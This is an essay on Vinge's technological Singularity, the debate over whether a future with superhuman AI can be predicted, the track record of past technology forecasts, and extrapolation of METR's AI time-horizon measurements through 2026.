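The formulas of von Foerster and Korotayev reach infinity on a fixed date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Vernor Vinge borrowed the word for an event in which nothing has to become infinite. Vinge (2005) explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* that a singularity in mathematics is a place where a function loses some regular property. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

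Vinge's Singularity is the point at which superhuman intelligence makes our models of the future useless. Kurzweil uses the same word for a period, around 2045, in which technology changes extremely fast but continuously. He stresses that growth rates stay finite and that the change will look abrupt only to people with today's limited minds. A forecaster can therefore extend Kurzweil's curve through his Singularity, but Vinge thought any curve drawn before the Singularity would be of little use after it.

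### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge traced the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which they had discussed how technology kept advancing faster. This seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary human progress in mind. Vinge believed that without superhuman minds, such progress would only produce more technical riches than people could absorb.

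The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind Vinge's argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Vinge accepted the mechanism but doubted that such a machine would be a tool for humans, any more than humans are tools for rabbits.

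### The argument of 1993

Vinge began with forecasts of computer hardware. In August 1992, the computer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years (2002 to 2032). Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

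The hardware trend gives a date only if we know how much hardware a mind needs. One minority at the workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, and another suspected that they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, they would close the smaller gap in 20 years, by 2012, and the larger one in 66 years, by 2058.

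Hardware also has to lead to superhuman minds, and Vinge saw four ways this could happen. Researchers might build an intelligent computer, a large network might become intelligent together with its users, people might link themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident. If each had an independent 30% chance of working, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would work. But Vinge noted that the first three depend on better hardware, and in 2003 notes included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route does too, indirectly. The routes are therefore not independent, so the true chance could be much nearer 30%.

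The next premise is that superhuman minds would speed up progress and build still better minds. Vinge argued for this by comparing humans with other animals. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests a change by whether creatures live or die. Humans can simulate the outcome in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran these simulations much faster still would be as different from us as we are from other animals.

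Vinge's last premise, which he left mostly implicit, is that our models of the future assume actors of roughly human ability. An economist who predicts the effect of a tax considers what people would do to avoid it, but cannot work out what a taxpayer far cleverer than any economist would do. Vinge believed that science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, when their most careful extrapolations ended at "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge (2010) states the premise more directly, saying that the leading players after the agricultural and industrial revolutions were still human, but that those after the Singularity would have intelligence beyond ours. Vinge concluded that people would have to discard their models.

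### Using a trend to predict where trends fail

Vinge extended a trend in hardware to predict the date after which trends would stop being a guide. This is consistent. Someone drifting in a canoe at 5 kilometres an hour, 10 kilometres above a waterfall, can predict from the river's speed so far that they will go over the edge in two hours, even though that speed is a poor guide to how the canoe will fall.

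Past improvement in hardware cannot show that prediction will later fail, just as a canoeist cannot tell from the speed of the water upstream that a waterfall is ahead. Vinge based his claim about what would follow the Singularity on an argument about superhuman minds, so evidence that hardware kept improving could support his date but not that claim. Progress may also speed up before the Singularity. If AI that is not yet superhuman takes over part of the work of designing chips and software, the old trend could fail early, and Vinge's date would then be too late.

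Vinge later became warier of extrapolation. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told computer specialists, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". He advised them to prepare several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Three of his own scenarios depended on what happened to the growth of computing power. If it collapsed, the world would lose its computers. If it levelled off, programmers would spend centuries maintaining old software. If it continued for long enough, a Singularity would follow. This use of the trend is more defensible than his 1993 forecast because each scenario is conditional on the trend instead of assuming that it continues.

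### Whether change would be fast

Vinge's conclusion combines three claims that people can accept or reject separately: that change will be very fast, that nobody can know in advance what the change will be, and that nothing at all can be said about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of responses from Hanson and others. He asked whether it would count as a Singularity if superhuman minds arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people could still predict what came next. He thought this was purely a question about words, but worth settling so that people did not misunderstand one another.

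The claim about speed depends on how hard it is for a mind to improve itself. Hanson described an engineer who works on becoming 1% smarter and whose extra intelligence shortens every later task. Suppose the first improvement takes a month. If each further 1% needs the same amount of work, each step is slightly quicker than the last, and the total time for infinitely many steps is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months.

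Intelligence would grow hyperbolically, becoming infinite in under eight and a half years. If each step instead needs 1% more work than the one before, every step takes a month and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every six years. If each step needs 2% more work, each takes longer than the last and the growth rate keeps falling.

Hanson thought the work would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. For decades, computers had made engineers much "smarter" without accelerating Moore's law, because the chips they designed were getting more complicated too. This is good evidence about people with better tools, but people were still doing the thinking. AI systems now do part of the research on AI, so forecasters can study the question more directly.

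The philosopher Max More objected that even a superhuman mind would have to run experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" and pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved.

Vinge did not commit to one speed. In notes from 2003, he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds gain control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In a 2008 essay quoted by Gizmodo, he based the possibility of a hard takeoff partly on how fast malicious software such as the Slammer worm can spread, and partly on the rise of humans among the animals. Neither comparison supports a takeoff within hours very well. Slammer spread across computers that people had already built and connected, and the rise of humans was sudden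 only by the standards of evolution. If machines repeated that 100,000-year process thousands of times faster, it could still take decades.

### Whether the content would be unknowable

Someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play those moves and be just as strong. Yudkowsky (2007) uses this reasoning to explain the strongest form of Vinge's view, that predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires a mind at least as intelligent. Nobody in 1993 could have described an invention that only a superhuman mind could make.

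Yudkowsky replied that a weak player can still predict who will win. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagines playing chess against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. For every position, he estimates the probability of each move Kasparov might make. A computer then plays by choosing moves at random with those probabilities. In any given position, Yudkowsky's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet he expects to beat the computer easily and lose to Kasparov. An unlikely move from the computer is probably a blunder, while one from Kasparov probably means Yudkowsky has missed something.

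An observer who cannot predict a player's moves can still predict the result, but only by knowing what the player wants. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can be confident of arriving. If the visitor did not know where the friend wanted to go, knowing that the friend was good at finding the way would not help predict the destination.

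Chess also has only three results, and its rules confine play to the board. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do there, but Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that the novice can easily understand what the program can do in the wider world. For example, it will not knock over the pieces. A superhuman mind with access to laboratories, factories and markets could bring about many more outcomes. Kasparov's victories over other people also form a large reference class, but there is no record of contests between humanity and a mind that surpasses it at everything.

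Bostrom suggested that people could work out what such a mind would want from the values of those who built it. The broad outcome would then be predictable if its makers succeeded in giving it the values they intended. Bostrom recognised that they might make a serious mistake. Even if they didn't, it could be hard to calculate what would best serve those values. For example, someone might know that a machine's goal was to maximise pleasure without knowing what kind of universe would contain the most pleasure.

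Yudkowsky's reply therefore refutes the idea that all prediction requires equal intelligence. It provides a conditional forecast that if the machine has a certain goal and is able to achieve it, it will probably do so. How it would do so remains as unknown as Vinge supposed.

### Whether nothing at all can be said

Vinge stated the claim more strongly at some times than at others. In a 1995 interview for *Wired*, which Elon University reproduces, he described things beyond the Singularity as "completely unknowable". In the two talks of 2005, he called them only "intrinsically less knowable" than the results of earlier advances. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, used stronger language again and compared our position to that of a flatworm trying to imagine opera.

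Vinge's argument cannot depend on the strongest version of the claim, because his 1993 essay makes several predictions about life after the Singularity. He expects much faster progress and considers human extinction possible. He also argues that people can influence the outcome through the conditions they set beforehand, since small actions can have large effects. Bostrom pointed out that people would have no reason to try this if they could know nothing about the consequences.

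Kurzweil answered that people "have sufficient powers of abstraction to make meaningful statements" about life after the Singularity. He had found it hard to see past that point when he wrote his first book in the 1980s, but felt able to after thinking about it for 20 years. He predicted, for example, that most human experience would take place in virtual reality, and that the new intelligence would continue human civilisation because it would derive from human designs. Meaningful statements can still be unreliable. Independent volunteers rated fewer than half of Kurzweil's statements about life in 2009 right.

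The physicist Michael Nielsen offered a more modest test, in which a future is at least partly predictable if we have grounds for considering some possibilities more probable than others. Nielsen thought physics provides such grounds, because even a superhuman mind very probably cannot send signals faster than light. Such a mind would have to wait more than eight years for a reply from the nearest star beyond the Sun, which is about four light years away. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about future political and economic institutions, which most people would want to know about.

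Hanson was willing to apply economics, and argued that a mind which does certain calculations faster lowers the cost of some kinds of production. This raises total output once, but doesn't necessarily make it grow faster afterwards. For instance, halving the cost of tasks that make up a tenth of all spending saves about 5% of the total. Hanson also rejected the comparison with animals, because a goldfish cannot understand people when it seems incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have general language and can reason about minds unlike their own. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a wall.

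Basic economic ideas such as scarcity and competition don't depend on how clever the participants are, so Hanson's argument is a good reason not to give up on forecasting altogether. But it works best if many superhuman minds trade and compete. Bostrom agreed that competition would make some of their behaviour predictable, but suspected there might not be several independent competitors. If a single mind controlled everything, there would be no market prices or rival firms.

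Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists specific problems to prepare for, including new weapons, a seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, and the legal rights of digital beings. Most of these would arise while superhuman minds were taking over the work of invention. Vinge accepted in 2010 that people might be learning more about this period, though not about the world that would follow.

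### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had given a more general argument against predicting history. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, Popper claimed to have shown that such prediction is impossible "for strictly logical reasons". He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict what people will discover, so nobody can predict the course of history. Anyone who had predicted the theory of relativity in full in 1890 would have discovered it then, and it would no longer have been future knowledge.

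Popper's obstacle does not depend on superhuman intelligence. It applied equally to the inventors of the steam engine, who had ordinary human intelligence. If ignorance of future discoveries were enough to make forecasting impossible, forecasting would already have been impossible for centuries, and the Singularity would not change that.

Many forecasts still succeeded because they did not depend on what the discoveries would be. Moore's law held for decades even though nobody could have described the later chips in advance, and Farmer and Lafond forecast cheaper solar panels without saying how manufacturers would make them.

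Such totals can be steady because they add up many separate advances. Suppose a year's progress comes from n independent inventions of equal average size, and the typical error in predicting each one is as large as that average. The typical error for the whole year, as a share of the expected total, is then

1/√n.

This is 50% for four inventions and 10% for a hundred. A forecaster can make a useful estimate of the total while knowing almost nothing about any single invention.

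Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under stated conditions. He also warned against mistaking a trend for a law, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. Vinge's argument concerns this weakness of trends. Averaging over many inventions removes the effect of individual inventors' luck, but not an error that affects all the inventions at once. If superhuman minds replaced the inventors, the number and size of inventions could change together. The old base rate for mathematical conjectures failed in a similar way in 2026, when AI systems began producing the proofs.

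### Signs that Vinge was wrong

In 1993, Vinge described what people should expect to see if no Singularity was coming. In that case, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complicated machines. Computers would be excellent at processing sound and pictures, but nothing would ever "wake up".

By 2003 Vinge thought the best argument against the Singularity was that programmers might never learn to organise such powerful hardware. He proposed a half-joking rule that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under this rule, each millionfold increase in hardware power would add the same amount to that maximum, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear improvement in software. Nobody can check the rule without an agreed measure of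 effectiveness, but Vinge also suggested watching progress on large software projects and in applying methods from biology to highly parallel computers.

In a 2007 talk, Vinge described an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Buyers then lose interest in faster chips, and manufacturers stop improving them even though physics would allow it. In this scenario, ageing enthusiasts are still waiting for the Singularity in 2040.

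| Sign that no Singularity is coming | Year Vinge described it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware levels off because people cannot automate its design | 1993 | Not seen. Serial speed stalled, but computing power per dollar has kept growing |
| Methods from biology fail on highly parallel computers | 2003 | The opposite happened. Neural networks running on parallel chips are now solving open mathematical problems |
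| Only software engineers can create software | 2007 | Largely overturned. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies |
| Ambitious software projects fail more and more badly | 2007 | Mixed. Projects still fail, but the largest AI models have become far more capable |
| Demand for better chips falls because nobody can use them | 2007 | The opposite happened. AI developers want as much computing power as they can get |
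| Nobody builds a superhuman mind | 1993 and 2007 | Open. Vinge's range runs to 2030 |

Most of these signs now favour Vinge over people who expected software to hold hardware back. But they don't show that his Singularity has arrived. He defined it in 2007 as the creation of beings that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect, and today's systems still fall short of that in some respects. World economic output shows no sign of runaway growth either. If 2030 ends without superhuman intelligence, Vinge's date will have been wrong, though someone might still build it later.

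The signs all concern whether superhuman minds will arrive, so none of them tests Vinge's claim that prediction will fail. To test it, people would have to record forecasts before AI overtook humans in some field and compare them with what happened afterwards. Mathematics offers a small, informal test. Mathematicians had to discard the old rate of proofs as a guide, as Vinge would have expected, but they could still measure what the machines could do with tests such as First Proof.

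## How past technology forecasts turned out

Researchers who checked several collections of old technology forecasts found success rates from 3% to 89%. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the spread arises because the researchers disagreed about what counts as a success and which forecasts to leave out.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

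*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed when eight judges rated them. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts into homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The passing rule was so strict that a forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2 ("good") and one gave it a 3 ("not yet"), for an average of 2.125.

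Kahn and Wiener said that they themselves probably agreed with 90–95% of the forecasts on this list. Muehlhauser reads this as a prediction that at least 90 of the 100 innovations would arrive. He supports this reading with the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener gave even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range equals probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given everything on the main list more than 83%. Their accuracy was 45%, so they were very overconfident.

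It is harder to judge whether 45% was a good score because, as with Kurzweil's predictions, there is no baseline.

### Forecasts of when and forecasts of whether

In August 2012, Carie Mullins of the consulting firm The Tauri Group delivered a study of past technology forecasts to the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins co-authored, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference.

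Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more did, even though the rule gave them a wider window. They left out forecasts more than 20 years ahead because these were rare.

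Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable result. They asked ten senior Army scientists to rate 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020, taken from works of the 1990s, including one novel. The ratings ran from 0 (not true) to 1 (entirely true) and averaged 0.76. A statement scored 1 if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a finished system, put it on sale or brought it into use, even experimentally.

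The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies scored early arrivals differently. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a weapon for 2020 and it entered service in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success because the weapon existed by 2020, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because it arrived about eight years before the window their rule allowed.

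Kott and Perconti also made choices that affected the score they reported. They excluded statements too vague to assess and removed caveats, so "X is possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available". When they instead accepted any statement that pointed to a promising and active line of research, even if the technology never worked, 89% passed.

Forecasts about information technologies such as sensors and communications scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright had found a similar gap in Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, with about 80% accurate in computing and communications and under half in other fields. But part of the gap in the military forecasts comes from how Kott and Perconti built their list. Its nine statements about direct-fire weapons included two contradictory pairs. In one pair, one forecaster said an aerial gunship would carry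 an electromagnetic gun, and another said no ground or air platform would. At most seven of the nine statements could therefore have been right.

### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

In 2022, two writers reviewed the record of well-known futurists and came to opposite conclusions. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, used predictions that the consultancy Arb Research had collected from the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The predictions looked at least 30 years ahead, but most had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned one based on how far ahead the writer looked on average.

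Karnofsky excluded ambiguous predictions and near misses from each hit rate. The last column gives the hit rate if all of them count as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate with those counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's success rate would be 56% if all his ambiguous predictions counted as right. The treatment of ambiguous predictions matters even more in small samples. For difficult technological predictions with a definite date, Asimov had five right, one wrong and four ambiguous, so his success rate is 83% if the ambiguous ones are excluded and 50% if they count as wrong.

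Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right. Karnofsky thought the three science fiction writers he reviewed had done about as well as one might expect from thoughtful people making casual guesses.

The software engineer Dan Luu graded the predictions of futurists from a Wikipedia list and found their records very poor. Luu scored Kurzweil at 7% accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. Many others had made predictions too vague to score.

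Luu read each prediction literally and counted near misses as misses. Luu would also have rejected some predictions that Arb marked as right, such as a statement that computers "may well" come to foster human creativity, because nothing could prove it false. But strict grading explains only part of their disagreement, since Asimov still scores at least 35% on Arb's ratings when every doubtful case is counted against him. Luu and Arb also examined mostly different people.

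Both reviews cover Kurzweil, and they differ partly for statistical reasons. Karnofsky relied on volunteers' ratings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. About 12% of the individual ratings were "true", but when Luu looked at the average rating for each prediction, only three of the 105 were closest to "true".

Luu's percentages also have weaknesses. One person did the grading, and for Kaku and Dixon it covered only part of one book each. Literal grading also gives no credit for a prediction that came true a year late, which may be unfair to a forecast made 50 years ahead.

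Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions in their reviews. Karnofsky wanted to know whether people can say anything useful about the distant future, and a writer who gets a third of difficult predictions right shows that they can. Luu wanted to know whether to believe a futurist's next prediction as written, and even Asimov's record is too poor for that. Karnofsky's conclusion also supports an argument he was making at the time, that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and Luu thought he had judged doubtful cases in that argument's favour.

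### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies that could answer the title's question and found none good enough. Some forecasts are hard to score because their wording is vague. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet reached that point in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

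Precise forecasts are easier to check, but scoring them only as right or wrong ignores how close they came. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.2 billion. A strict judge would mark the forecast wrong, although it was only about 3% too high.

Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely gave probabilities or expected anyone to check their work. Without probabilities, their calibration is hard to judge, because a forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each prediction but very overconfident if they were 90% sure. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up study from Mullins, but it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to odd verdicts. He advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

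The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by giving forecasters precise questions and scoring their probabilities. Muehlhauser found that expert accuracy in Tetlock's early work declined less over time than he had expected, though people often cite that work as evidence that accuracy falls towards chance after five years. In Tetlock's later tournaments, the best performers, known as superforecasters, were about as accurate a year before a question closed as they were four months before. But most of those questions closed within six months, so they offer little evidence about forecasts decades ahead.

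### Forecasts of AI

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts gave much the same dates as non-experts, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open.

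Armstrong and Sotala could not measure accuracy in the usual way, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. Every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, and the rest could not yet be judged. Forecasters often predicted AI within 15 to 25 years, which for a prediction made in 2012 means between 2027 and 2037. The sample may also have contained too many early dates, since someone who expects AI in 300 years has little reason to publish a forecast.

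A tournament held between June and October 2022 provides better evidence. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

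| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average chance of about 10%, yet all of them happened. The same general improvement in language models was behind all four, so the forecasts are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. But that mistake concerned the trend that mattered most for forecasting AGI.

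The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't sceptical of technological change in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and experts expected 60 times as much. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on these climate questions. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

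In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. So far, a good short-range record gives little guidance about whose long-range estimates to trust.

Another tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a panel of experts who forecast AI progress repeatedly, so that researchers can track how their expectations change.

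### Which methods did better

Simple extrapolation has the best record in these studies, mainly for measured quantities over short periods. Fye and colleagues found quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that in Mullins's study, trend methods did better than expert opinion specifically at predicting when something would happen.

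In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Their overall score therefore doesn't show that they would have predicted the jump in AI's mathematical ability.

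Albright thought the computing forecasts of 1967 succeeded because chips and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper, and advised forecasters to look for similar trends. But it is hard to know which trends will last. The economist John Kay points out that anyone who had projected the pace of change in transport, materials and medicines from 1966 would have expected far more progress than happened. They would have underestimated progress only in electronics.

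Forecasters can predict a trend correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon was roughly right in 1998 that phone lines would get cheaper, but inferred that most households in rich countries would have several of them by 2005. Luu found better predictions among people who knew a field in detail. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and some Microsoft executives in the 1990s foresaw the importance of the web browser. But Luu picked these people from memory, partly because they had been right. Steve Ballmer also had excellent information as Microsoft's chief executive, yet he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant market share.

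None of these studies provides a comparable score for forecasts from explicit causal models, such as Davidson's model of AI timelines. Most of these forecasts are for dates that have not arrived.

Selection also makes some forecasters look better than they are. Luu notes that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise, and few people will look up the other 480. Forecasters can also improve their records by choosing only safe questions. The economist Bryan Caplan had, by his own count, won all 23 of his settled bets by 2022, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. This is a sound way to win bets, but it would rarely identify a transformative technology before most people could see it coming.

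Kott and Perconti acknowledge a related limitation of the scoring studies, which checked whether the predicted technologies appeared but not whether the forecasters had missed others that did. A list of 81 correct predictions would have earned a perfect score even if it left out the most important weapon of the period.

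## Extrapolating AI progress

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a rule that extended current trends did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Applying such a rule to AI requires a measure of ability with a long enough record. The best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

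### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes people, the system's chance of success is

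1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The even odds of success on two-hour tasks are an average, and the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

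### The doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the longest horizon of any AI system had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. If the trend continued and applied to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within five years.

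In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the apparent speed-up came from revising the collection of tasks. The revision lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

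METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports new results of a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for systems such as GPT-6 Astra.

The table extrapolates from o3 at three different rates to show how well a forecaster in 2025 would have predicted that. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, 17 months after o3. At one doubling every seven months, that is 2.4 doublings, which turn o3's 110 minutes into about ten hours. Other forecasters already suspected a faster pace. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days.

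| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues | 10 hours |
| 135 days | ryan_greenblatt | 26 hours |
| 89 days | METR, January 2026 | 103 hours |
| | Reported for GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

The forecast from the longest record was too low by a factor of four, while a forecast from the shortest, which METR didn't publish until 2026, would have been too high by a factor of two and a half. Forecasters have to decide how much past data to use, and they can't tell from the fit of the line alone.

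Forecasts that give probabilities are better suited to this uncertainty. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Because the recent pace might be faster, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra already thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). GPT-6 Astra's horizon is close to 40 hours, which is surprising but well within the range of the January forecast.

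### Few long tasks, and guesses about their length

These horizons become less certain as they get longer. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November 2026 collection has longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

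These errors affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, every point on a logarithmic chart would be too high by the same distance, but the slope would be correct. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR recruited better people for the harder tasks. It would then have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, and the slope would be wrong too.

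The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A tenfold rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by February 2025. Some of the acceleration that METR dates to 2024 may have come from progress through this easier range. But the growth from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 40 hours with GPT-6 Astra was above that range, and the horizon still doubled every 3.6 months on average.

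### The choice of success rate

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons at 80% success as well:

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

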